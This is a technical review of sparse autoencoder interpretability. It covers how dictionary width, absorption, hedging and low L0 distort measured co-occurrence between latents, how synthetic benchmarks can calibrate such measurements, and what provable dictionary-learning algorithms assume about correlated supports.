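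A wider dictionary can also split one broad latent into several finer ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the standard example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) splits into one for its digits, one for its letters and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchical concepts like this one. A split is therefore weak evidence about how the language model organizes the concept.

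Splitting latents can break up a cluster without changing lift. Suppose two latents each fire 700 times and share 400 of those firings, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. In a wider SAE, each splits into five latents that fire 140 times each, and the 400 joint firings spread evenly over the 25 pairs between the two groups. Each new pair shares 16 firings, so its Jaccard similarity is 0.06, but its lift is the same as the original pair's. A Jaccard threshold of 0.1 would keep the original edge and remove all 25 new ones.

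The finer latents don't always exclude each other, either. In vision SAEs, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found latents whose Jaccard similarity with their closest sibling exceeded 0.5, with about 1,700 in an SAE for CLIP, a model of images and text, and 700 in one for the image model DINO. The paper calls these latents potentially redundant.

If splitting gave every latent its own token, no two latents could fire together. This extreme form of splitting accounts for little of the change in GPT-2 Small. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of single-token latents rose only from 0.8 to 1.48 per cent as dictionary width grew from 4 to 32 times the model's dimension.

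Some of the latents added in a wider SAE are new rather than finer versions of old ones. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one that fired on "make sure". Adding new latents increased L0, while replacing old latents with their finer versions reduced it on average. The nearly constant L0 in wide SAEs may therefore be the net result of these two opposite changes, and the new latents could be more or less dependent than the old ones.

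Increasing width can also reduce one known problem while worsening another. Narrow SAEs can mix correlated features into one latent, which extra width fixed in the toy model in *Feature Hedging* (2025). Absorption, which removes joint firings between general and specific latents, got worse with width in the Gemma Scope tests in *SAEBench* (2025).

### Clusters that may grow

Clarke and colleagues expect clusters that reflect ambiguity to behave differently from those that reflect composition. A wider SAE might have separate latents for more meanings of "how", and several of them might still have to fire when the meaning is unclear, so the cluster would grow. The SAE could instead learn a latent for each ambiguous combination, but a single latent couldn't show the balance between meanings as a mixture of latents does.

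They expect the opposite for the five latents that track positions in web links at a width of 24,576. A larger SAE could use one latent for each position, which would make the cluster disappear. Averages over all clusters can't test these predictions, because growth in one kind of cluster could cancel out decline in the other. Researchers would have to follow individual clusters from one width to the next.

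### A sound comparison

No later study seems to have repeated the co-occurrence measurement across widths, but work on other questions provides most of the methods needed to do so.

1. **Vary width and L0 separately.** *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-160M at three widths and three L0 levels, with several seeds for each. The GPT-2 SAEs instead shared one sparsity penalty, and L0 still rose by about a fifth between the narrowest and widest. Toy networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) show why the two need separating. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count of features kept growing with width, but it levelled off with a stronger one.
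2. **Use several seeds and one SAE design.** *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs with different seeds share a smaller fraction of latents as width or L0 increases. Design matters as well. In *Beyond SAEs*, ReLU dictionaries at the smallest width and an L0 near 32 had an average of 247 duplicate latents, while TopK dictionaries had 15.
3. **Run every SAE on the same tokens.** The main count should use a cutoff of zero, and dead latents should not count towards the width. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), up to 90 per cent of latents can be dead in large SAEs without measures to prevent it.
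4. **Subtract what chance would produce.** The baseline should come from shuffled tables that keep each latent's firing count and the number of active latents on each token.
5. **Match latents across widths.** This shows what happened to each associated pair in the narrower dictionary.

SAEs of different widths will still differ in reconstruction quality when their L0 is matched. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 at the smallest width to 1.21 at a width of 49,152. A wider SAE captures more of the activation vector, so some differences in co-occurrence may come from information that the narrower SAE left out.

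For the fourth step, one possible summary is the share of joint firings that exceed the baseline:

$$X = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; n_{ij} - E_{ij})}{\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}}.$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the average joint count in the shuffled tables. The shuffle preserves the total number of joint firings, so $X$ is the fraction of them that would have to move to other pairs for the table to match the baseline. Unlike the average co-occurrence rate, $X$ doesn't automatically shrink as the dictionary grows.

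Noise still affects $X$. With 30 active latents, equal firing rates and 2.048 million tokens, chance alone would give an $X$ of about 0.7 per cent at width 768 and 48 per cent at width 49,152. Computing $X$ for a shuffled table shows how large this noise is, but subtracting it isn't exact, because noise and real associations can cancel out within a pair. It is better to use enough text to keep the noise small. An average of 100 joint firings per pair takes about 68,000 tokens at width 768 and 278 million at width 49,152. The researcher can then repeat the narrow SAE's measurement on random subsets of the documents to see how much of any difference between the SAEs comes from smaller counts.

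Matching latents one to one fails when a latent in one SAE splits into several in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if a latent splits exactly into parts with the same direction, its activation similarity with each part is the square root of that part's share of its squared activation. With four equal parts, each similarity is only 0.5. Their method therefore divides each latent's total squared activation among several counterparts in the other SAE. It also resamples documents for both SAEs together, so the uncertainty estimate accounts for both having processed the same text.

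A simpler method is to measure coverage, the fraction of a wider-dictionary latent's firings on which a given narrower-dictionary latent also fires. If a latent splits exactly into several latents in the wider dictionary, each of them has a coverage of 1. But *Tree SAE* (2026) describes two latents in one SAE that had a coverage of 0.98 and represented completely different concepts, so a match needs a second check, which decoder directions can provide. Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs and found that cosine similarities above 0.5 explained 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity.

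After matching, the researcher can take two associated latents, A and B, from the narrow SAE and look at the tokens where both fired. The wide SAE's activity on those tokens helps separate the explanations:

| Activity in the wide SAE | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| One latent fires for the combination, and no separate latents for A and B do | A combined latent, such as "red circle" |
| Finer versions of A and B fire together, with about the same lift | Splitting without a change in dependence |
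| More latents for alternative meanings fire together on ambiguous tokens | A growing ambiguity cluster |
| Versions of A and B still exist, but their lift is close to 1 with a large expected count | Greater independence |

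## How the autoencoder distorts the dependence it reports

Even a perfect count of joint firings describes only the latents. A latent can stay silent when its feature is present, or fire when it isn't. Some of these errors do little harm. Let $u_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active in the language model and 0 otherwise. Suppose latent $i$ fires on a fraction $r_i$ of the tokens with its feature and a fraction $f_i$ of the tokens without it, and that its errors are unrelated to other features and to other latents' errors. Then

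$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = (r_i - f_i)(r_j - f_j)\operatorname{Cov}(u_i, u_j).$$

If each latent fires more often with its feature than without it, the covariance between the latents has the same sign as the covariance between the features but is closer to zero. Independent features still give independent latents. If latents sometimes fail to fire when their features are present but never fire when they are absent, lift doesn't change.

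SAE training also produces errors in which latent $i$ responds to whether feature $j$ is present. These errors can hide a dependence between features, reverse its apparent sign or make independent features look dependent.

### Absorption

Absorption happens when one feature occurs only together with a broader one. *Feature Hedging* gives the example of a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents.

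The pressure towards sparse codes causes the general latent to be inactive on tokens where the specific feature also occurs. Let the general feature have direction $a_g$ and the specific one $a_s$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A token with both features at strength 1 has the vector $a_g + a_s$. The SAE can reconstruct this vector exactly with two latents of strength 1, or with a single latent of strength 1.41 that points along $a_g + a_s$. The single latent gives a sparser code and a smaller sum of activations. The general latent must then be inactive on this token, so its encoder learns to subtract the specific feature. For a token with vector $y$, it computes $a_g \cdot y - a_s \cdot y$, which is 1 when the general feature occurs alone and 0 when both occur.

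Suppose the general feature is active on 10 per cent of tokens and the specific one on 2 per cent, always within the first. The true phi is

$$\phi = \frac{0.02 - 0.10 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} = 0.43.$$

With complete absorption, the general latent fires on only 8 per cent of tokens and never together with the specific one:

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 0.08 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} = -0.04.$$

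This is the lowest phi that latents with these rates can have. A perfectly nested pair of features therefore looks like a pair that completely excludes each other. Partial absorption gives values in between:

| Specific feature's tokens on which the general latent is silent | General latent's firing rate | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | 0.43 |
| Half | 9% | 5.6 | 0.20 |
| 92% | 8.2% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
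| All | 8% | 0 | −0.04 |

In the third row, the two latents pass any test of independence. In a Jaccard graph, complete absorption removes the edge between them, as may have happened with "one" in the number-word cluster. Absorption also lowers the average size of phi, so a drop like the one Levinson reported for the MetaSAEs penalty doesn't by itself show that latents have become more independent.

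The decoder and encoder weights can reveal absorption even though the co-occurrence counts can't. In the example, the general and specific latents never fire together, yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The general latent's encoder also has a negative component along the specific feature, while its decoder has no component along it. *Feature Hedging* treats this mismatch between encoder and decoder as characteristic of absorption.

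Counting the general feature as present whenever either latent in such a pair fires would bring phi back to 0.43, but it assumes the nesting that the measurement was supposed to establish. Labeled text would provide independent evidence. For US cities, a researcher could check how often the general latent fails to fire on each name in a list of cities.

### Too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features leaves some features without a latent of their own. If a missing feature is correlated with one that has a latent, training mixes part of the missing feature into that latent, an effect called feature hedging.

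The simplest experiment in *Feature Hedging* uses two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active, and an SAE with one latent. The first feature is active on a quarter of samples. The experiment varies how often the second accompanies it:

| Relation between the features | Second feature's rate with the first | Its rate without the first | True phi | What the latent learned |
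|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | The first feature only |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | A mixture at a sparsity penalty of 0.001, but the first only at 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.11 | The first, minus some of the second |

A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixing in the nested or negative case, because mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often in those cases. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases, but in the nested case a second latent leads to absorption.

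The reconstruction error explains the mixing. Let the first feature occur alone with probability $a$ and together with the second with probability $b$, and let the latent's direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second. If the same direction serves as encoder and decoder, the expected squared error is

$$a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$. A pure latent, with $\theta = 0$, is best only if the features never occur together. In the nested experiment, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, so the best latent contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. This simplified formula leaves out the SAE's offsets, but it agrees well with the quarter that the trained SAE learned.

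Hedging hides dependence when two correlated features share one latent, because there is no pair of latents to count. It can also create dependence. If two latents each contain a quarter of the same missing feature, that feature slightly raises both pre-activations whenever it is active. Suppose the missing feature and the two features the latents represent each occur on 1 per cent of tokens and are almost independent. If the increase is enough to make both latents fire, their lift will be about 25. If it stays below their thresholds, it will change only how strongly they fire.

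To measure hedging in real SAEs, *Feature Hedging* added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unaltered copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. The score is the size of this change minus what random directions would give. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. When a single latent was added, which responded to style sheets in web pages, the old latent that lost the most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to them. The score measures changes in direction, so it doesn't show how many joint firings hedging adds or removes.

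A wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption, and the opposite is true of Matryoshka SAEs. Their first few latents learn to reconstruct the input on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on. This discourages gaps in the general latents, but each inner group is a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the inner group a quarter of the usual weight made the two errors nearly cancel. Comparing a standard SAE with a Matryoshka SAE of the same width and L0 would show which associations are sensitive to this tradeoff.

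### Too few active latents

An SAE that is wide enough can still mix features if it allows too few active latents per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40 per cent of samples, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. During training, its latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature, but no part of one another. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of the first feature instead.

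A repeat of the test used 50 features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still had many correct latents, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Even so, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true feature directions limited to the same L0 (4.88). Better reconstruction is therefore not evidence of more accurate latents when L0 is too low. Correcting the L0 during training fully fixed an SAE that had started too high, at 20, but only partly fixed one that had started too low, at 2.

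Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that separate latents don't minimize the error when two features sometimes occur together but only one latent may fire. In their numerical example, the first feature occurs alone on 40 per cent of samples and with the second on another 40 per cent, while the second never occurs alone. They keep one latent fixed on the second feature and show that the error is lowest when the other mixes both features. If both latents can change, the error falls to zero when one represents the first feature alone and the other represents the combination. This is the absorption solution, so a low L0 can encourage both mixing and absorption.

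A low L0 also removes joint firings directly. If every token has 11 active features but the SAE keeps only five, it records 10 pairs per token instead of 55. If the SAE dropped features at random, lift would fall by only 12 per cent, because the firing rates would fall too. But SAEs tend to drop weak features, so if one feature is weak when another is active, the SAE would miss most of their joint firings.

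For language models, nobody knows the true L0. The researchers used the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide, because mixing makes latents more alike. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect labeled concepts also worked best at an L0 of around 200. This evidence is suggestive, but the average for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0s, and the right L0 depends on the model and the SAE's width.

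Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Clarke and colleagues probably used, though the right L0 for that smaller model could be well below 200. Checking is easier for Gemma 2 2B, because the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 already cover a wide range of L0s. A researcher could repeat a co-occurrence count at several L0s without training anything.

### Overlap in the model itself

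Both the cosine guide and the decoder sign of absorption work best if the model's own features are nearly perpendicular. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a reason to doubt that correlated features are. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and trained a small autoencoder to compress each word list into a few hundred numbers and reconstruct it. The features are the words, so their true co-occurrence is known.

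If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, the autoencoder reconstructs the word's presence $u_i$ as

$$\hat{u}_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,u_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words. It can help reconstruction, although the usual account treats it as noise and concludes that directions should overlap as little as possible. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a positive overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct both. Words that occurred together did end up with similar directions, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when training also penalized large weights.

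If a language model arranges its features in this way, similar decoder directions may be accurate rather than a sign of hedging or absorption. The overlap could also inflate co-occurrence counts. For example, if the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an encoder that points along "Christmas" responds to "December" alone at 30 per cent of the strength of "December". If the threshold is low, the Christmas latent would fire on tokens where only "December" is active.

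SAEs can learn to avoid this because their encoder directions needn't match their decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured interference between latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\, p_{ij}\, \mu_{ij},$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the mean product of the two strengths when both latents fire. They trained SAEs of four designs on the small language model Pythia-160M. When the encoder and decoder had to share directions of length 1 and the encoder had no offset, latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have nearly perpendicular directions. With separate encoders, as in most SAEs, many such pairs had positively overlapping decoder directions. Each latent's encoder nevertheless responded only weakly to the other's decoder direction, which should limit false joint firings.

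The SAE's design also partly determines how strongly phi agrees with decoder geometry, which affects how to interpret the agreement that Li and colleagues found. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure describes learned latents, not the concepts behind them, and that absorption changes it. For the fully absorbed pair above, $p_{ij}$ is zero, so the interference is zero too, even though the features always interact when the specific one is active.

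### Synthetic data with known supports

Measuring these distortions requires data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator for such data at a realistic scale. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with random directions adjusted to be as close to perpendicular as possible. On average, 34 features are active per sample. A few features are very common and most are rare.

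To decide which features fire, the generator draws a correlated set of normally distributed numbers, one per feature:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; FF^\top + \operatorname{diag}(\delta)\big), \qquad u_i = 1 \text{ if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i).$$

The threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$. The matrix $F$ has 25 columns of random entries with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta$ raises each variance to 1. Two hidden numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. For two features that each fire on 1 per cent of samples, a hidden correlation of $+0.05$ gives a lift of about 1.4 but a phi of only 0.004.

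Much stronger dependence comes from 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the features. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire on a sample. These rules divide the pairs as follows:

| Pair | Number of pairs | True dependence |
|---|---|---|
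| One feature above the other in a tree | 29,184 | Lift is 1 divided by the broader feature's rate |
| Same tree, neither above the other | 427,776 | They never fire together |
| All others | 133.8 million | Weak, in either direction |

The benchmark's recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. As the researchers increased the scale of the random correlations from 0 to 0.25, most SAEs explained more of the variance in the activation vectors, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. The Matryoshka SAE didn't explain more variance, apparently because of dead latents. The overall pattern fits the account of mixing, but the test covers only weak correlations. When $F$ grows too large, the generator shrinks it to keep every $\delta_i$ positive, so all scales above about 0.13 give the same typical hidden correlation of roughly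 0.08.

Even in the standard version, no SAE fully recovered the features. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, had an average F1 score of about 0.88. This score combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97, so the activation vectors contained most of the information needed to detect those features.

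### Calibrating a co-occurrence measurement

A researcher can use such data to test a whole co-occurrence measurement before trusting it on a language model:

1. Generate samples, record which features are active and compute the true lift of every pair from these records.
2. Train several SAEs of the design under study, varying the seed, width and L0.
3. Run the same counting, filtering, scoring and clustering on their latents as on the real SAE.
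4. Match latents to features by the similarity of their directions, and report how many features have no latent.
5. Compare measured with true lift separately for nested, exclusive and other pairs.

Separating the three kinds of pairs matters because only about one pair in 4,600 is nested, so an SAE could absorb all the nested pairs without visibly changing the average over all pairs. Computing the true lift from the recorded firings also avoids relying on conflicting descriptions of the generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe random correlations in addition to the trees, but in Chanin's later description of the same benchmark, tree roots and features outside the trees fire independently.

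If each latent in a pair fires on 88 per cent of its feature's occurrences and 88 per cent of its firings are correct, the formula for unrelated errors predicts that a true lift of 10 should give a measured lift of about 8. If the measured lift for nested pairs is much lower, the SAE's errors on one feature depend on the other, as they do in absorption.

The published metrics for SynthSAEBench don't include this comparison. They score reconstruction, decoder directions and how well each latent detects its own feature, but not the dependence between pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the benchmark to check whether common quality scores rose with the known accuracy of the latents, in 35 SAEs trained across five designs and seven L0s. One score tests whether removing a few latents can separate concepts that tend to occur together, such as a profession and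 a gender. When many latents were removed, this score was higher for less accurate SAEs.

Chanin also included a perfect SAE with the true directions and activations, and several broken ones, which would be good controls for co-occurrence too. The perfect SAE should reproduce the true lift of every pair it covers. One of the broken SAEs had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Shuffling them leaves the joint counts unchanged but matches latents to the wrong features, so any agreement with the true lifts should disappear.

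A calibration can't simply be inverted to correct a measurement, because different true values can produce the same measured one. A lift of 0 could come from an exclusive pair or from a nested pair with complete absorption. The synthetic data could show how often each explanation is right for pairs with a given lift, decoder similarity and encoder response. But that proportion would depend on how many nested pairs the generator produces, and nobody knows how common such pairs are in a language model.

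The benchmark also draws feature directions without regard to which features occur together, so it can't reproduce the overlap that Prieto and colleagues found. To get around this, a researcher could train an SAE on their autoencoder's compressed vectors and compare the latents' co-occurrence with that of the words in real text. The passages would probably have to be shorter than 20 lines, so that only a few words are active in each sample.

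## What provable dictionary learning algorithms assume about supports

Dictionary learning theory avoids the problem of distorted latents by starting from the true supports. Write $S$ for the support of a sample, and

$$q_i = \Pr[i \in S], \qquad q_{ij} = \Pr[i, j \in S].$$

These are the true counterparts of $p_i$ and $p_{ij}$. As before, $A$ has $M$ columns in $n$ dimensions, and at most $k$ of them are active in each sample.

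Some recovery theorems prove identifiability, meaning that the samples determine a single dictionary, even if finding it takes unlimited computing time. Others give a polynomial-time algorithm, which may need stronger assumptions. Most of them also require $A$ to be $\mu$-incoherent, meaning that its columns have unit length and the inner product of any two is at most $\mu/\sqrt{n}$.

### From independent entries to bounded joint probabilities

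Spielman, Wang and Wright gave the first polynomial-time guarantee in 2012, for square dictionaries ($M = n$). According to Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, the guarantee assumes that each coefficient is non-zero independently of the others, with probability of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The samples are the columns of a matrix $Y = AX$, and row $i$ of $X$ holds the coefficients of direction $i$ across all samples. Since $A$ is invertible, every row of $X$ is a weighted sum of rows of $Y$. The algorithm searches for the sparsest weighted sums of rows of $Y$. If the entries of $X$ are independent, mixing two rows of $X$ nearly doubles the number of non-zero entries, so the sparsest sums are the rows of $X$.

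This idea can fail when supports are dependent. Suppose all non-zero values are $+1$ or $-1$ with random signs. Rows $i$ and $j$ then cancel on half of the samples where both are active, so their sum is non-zero on a fraction $q_i + q_j - \tfrac{3}{2} q_{ij}$ of samples. If $j$ is active on more than two-thirds of the samples where $i$ is active, the sum is sparser than row $j$.

Arora, Ge and Moitra and, independently, Agarwal and colleagues then gave guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries. Arora, Ge and Moitra replaced independence with an upper bound on joint probabilities:

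$$\Pr[i_1, \dots, i_\ell \in S] \le \left(\frac{\tau k}{M}\right)^{\ell}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant and $\ell$ is a fixed group size. The bound is only an upper limit on how often directions occur together, so two directions may never do so. The algorithm builds a graph that links two samples if their inner product is large, which suggests that they share a direction. It then looks for communities in this graph, one for each direction. If two directions nearly always occur together, their communities contain nearly the same samples.

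When the condition covers larger groups, the guarantee holds for supports of up to about $\sqrt{n}$ directions. Arora and colleagues report that the limit for Agarwal and colleagues was $n^{1/4}/\mu$ or $n^{1/6}/\mu$, depending on the model.

### Pair probabilities bounded from both sides

The 2015 analysis by Arora and colleagues makes the following assumptions:

- $q_i$ is of order $k/M$, and $q_{ij}$ is of order $k^2/M^2$.
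- A coefficient averages zero given that any particular coefficient is non-zero. When non-zero, it has a mean square of 1 and is at least some constant $C$ in size.
- Given the support, the non-zero values are pairwise independent, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.
- $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt{n}/(\mu \log n)$, and $M$ is at most of order $n$.

"Of order" in the first line means within constant factors above and below, so the lift of every pair must lie between two positive constants. This is weaker than independence, but it rules out pairs that never occur together. It also rules out pairs in which one direction usually accompanies the other, because $q_{ij}/q_i$ can only be of order $k/M$. The limit on $k$ is also strict. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 1$, the formula gives about 11 active directions, before any constant factor.

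The algorithm starts from a rough estimate $b_i$ of each column and alternates between two steps. To decode a sample, it computes the inner product of $y$ with every $b_i$ and counts $i$ as active if the result exceeds $C/2$ in absolute value. This step needs no assumption about which directions occur together, because each other active direction adds interference of at most about $\mu/\sqrt{n}$ times its coefficient, and the limit on $k$ keeps the total small for every support.

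The second step updates the estimates, and here pair probabilities matter. On average, the update moves $b_i$ towards the true column $a_i$, apart from an error proportional to

$$\epsilon_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{q_{ij}}{q_i}\,\langle b_j, a_i \rangle\, b_j.$$

The error is present even when all the estimates are correct, and it grows with the conditional probability $q_{ij}/q_i$ and the overlap between the directions. If the inner product of directions $i$ and $j$ is 0.1, $j$ contributes 0.09 to the sum when it accompanies $i$ 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.001 when it accompanies $i$ 1 per cent of the time. Under the theorem's assumptions, the length of the whole sum is at most of order $k/n$.

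This bound uses only the upper limit on $q_{ij}$, so exclusive pairs would cause no problem in this step. A modified update rule, which projects out the column being updated, removes nearly all of the error. A variant closer to Olshausen and Field's original method also requires the probability that three directions occur together to be at most of order $k^3/M^3$.

### Reweighting by two samples

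The alternating algorithm needs initial estimates within about $1/\log n$ of the true columns. To find them, Arora and colleagues take two samples $u$ and $v$ and compute a weighted average over fresh samples $y$:

$$R_{uv} = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle u, y\rangle\,\langle v, y\rangle\; y y^\top\big].$$

Suppose $u$ and $v$ have only $a_1$ in common. A fresh sample tends to get a large weight in the average if it also contains $a_1$. Other samples get positive and negative weights that largely cancel. The average is then close to a multiple of $a_1 a_1^\top$, so it has one large singular value, and its leading singular vector gives $a_1$.

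The algorithm isn't given the pairs of samples that share exactly one direction, so it tries many pairs. It keeps a result if the first singular value is at least of order $k/M$ and the second is smaller by a factor of about $\log M$. The proof has to show that this test separates good pairs from bad ones.

A small example shows how correlated supports affect both parts. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be perpendicular, each active with probability $q$ and random values of $\pm 1$. Let $c = q_{12}/q$ be the chance that one is active given that the other is. If $u$ and $v$ share only $a_1$, and neither contains $a_2$, the part of the average that involves these two directions is

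$$q\,a_1 a_1^\top + c\,q\,a_2 a_2^\top.$$

The second term appears because a fraction $c$ of the samples that contain $a_1$ also contain $a_2$. If $u$ and $v$ instead both contain $a_1 + a_2$, the singular values are $q(1+3c)$ along $a_1 + a_2$ and $q(1-c)$ along $a_1 - a_2$. The algorithm should reject this pair.

| Chance $c$ that one direction accompanies the other | Second singular value ÷ first, sharing only $a_1$ | Same ratio, sharing $a_1 + a_2$ |
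|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent, if $q = 0.01$) | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Under independence, the algorithm accepts the first pair of samples and rejects the second. Above $c = 1/3$, the wrong pair looks better than the right one. At $c = 0.9$, the algorithm would discard $a_1$ and keep $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which isn't a column of the dictionary. The right pair also becomes hard to find, because few samples contain $a_1$ without $a_2$.

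The published proof avoids this by using the upper bound on $q_{ij}$. Every unwanted term involving two directions contains a factor of $q_{ij}$, which is smaller than $q_i$ by a factor of order $k/M$. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan point out that this argument fails when a group of directions occurs together most of the time. The unwanted terms are then as large as the wanted one, and the leading singular vector may be the sum of the directions in the group.

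Algorithms based on moments, which are averages of products of coefficients, have a similar weakness. Barak, Kelner and Steurer treat the columns as the hidden components of a higher-order moment of the data. For values of $\pm 1$, the fourth moment of $y$ along a direction $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\langle w, y\rangle^4 = \sum_i q_i \langle w, a_i\rangle^4 + 3\sum_{i \neq j} q_{ij}\,\langle w, a_i\rangle^2 \langle w, a_j\rangle^2.$$

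The first sum favors the columns, and the second favors mixtures of columns that occur together. For $a_1$ and $a_2$ above, the moment is larger along their mixture than along either column when $c$ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before. The algorithm therefore requires moments such as $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2 x_j^2]$ to be small compared with $\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$. If the nonzero values are $\pm 1$, the ratio of these two moments is the probability that $x_j$ is nonzero given that $x_i$ is.

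Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan describe the assumptions as similar to those of Arora, Ge and Moitra, except that they apply to groups that may grow slowly with the size of the problem. These assumptions allow supports almost as large as $n$, but Arora and colleagues note that the original algorithm takes exponential time to reach a useful accuracy of about $1/k$ per column.

### A few random supports among arbitrary ones

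All these algorithms compute averages over the whole dataset, so correlated supports can mislead them even if some of the data would be sufficient for recovery. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan designed an algorithm for this situation. They call their model semirandom and generate the samples as follows:

1. Draw a small fraction $\beta$ of the supports from a distribution with only weak positive dependence.
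2. Let an adversary, who can see these supports, choose all the others. The only restriction is that each has at most $k$ members.
3. Draw every non-zero value independently from one symmetric distribution, whose values have sizes between 1 and a constant $C$.
4. Shuffle the samples, so that the algorithm can't tell which supports were random.

In the random part, each direction is active with probability $k/M$, and for every set $T$ of up to order $\log M$ other directions,

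$$\Pr[i \in S \mid T \subseteq S] \le \frac{\tau k}{M}.$$

Knowing that a few other directions are active can therefore raise the probability that direction $i$ is active by at most a constant factor. The paper calls this "$\tau$-negatively correlated", although the condition allows some positive correlation when $\tau > 1$.

The adversary's samples still come from the true dictionary, so they add information about it, but they can dominate every average. The fraction $\beta$ can be as small as one over a power of the problem's size. A smaller $\beta$ requires more samples but doesn't affect the final accuracy or the allowed sparsity. If $M$ isn't much larger than $n$, the sparsity limit is $\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors, as in the 2015 result.

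The algorithm generates many candidate columns and then checks each one. For a candidate unit vector $z$, it computes $|\langle z, y\rangle|$ over many samples. If $z$ is a true column and the nonzero values are $\pm 1$, the results cluster near 1 when that column is active and near 0 when it is not. The false candidate $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ from the earlier example would give about 0.71 on every sample that contains only one of the two directions. A few such samples are enough to reject it, no matter how many others contain both.

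To generate candidates, the algorithm weights each sample by its inner products with an odd number (at least 15) of fixed samples and takes the average, which yields the most frequent columns. It then reweights the data so that undiscovered columns become the most frequent, and repeats.

In the analysis, joint probabilities no longer factor into products as they would for random supports. The proof relies instead on an inequality that holds for any supports of at most $k$ directions:

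$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{q_{ij}}{q_i} \le k - 1.$$

A direction can always co-occur with a few others, but not with many. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is still far from practical, because it considers every possible choice of 15 fixed samples, and there are nearly $10^{33}$ such choices from just 1,000 samples.

### Conditions for identifiability

The same check also gives identifiability results. With unlimited time, one can test every vector in a fine grid of possible directions instead of generating candidates, so the samples only need to be sufficient to rule out every false candidate. Earlier identifiability results either relied on strong assumptions about the distribution or required every possible support to appear in the data, which takes about $M^k$ samples.

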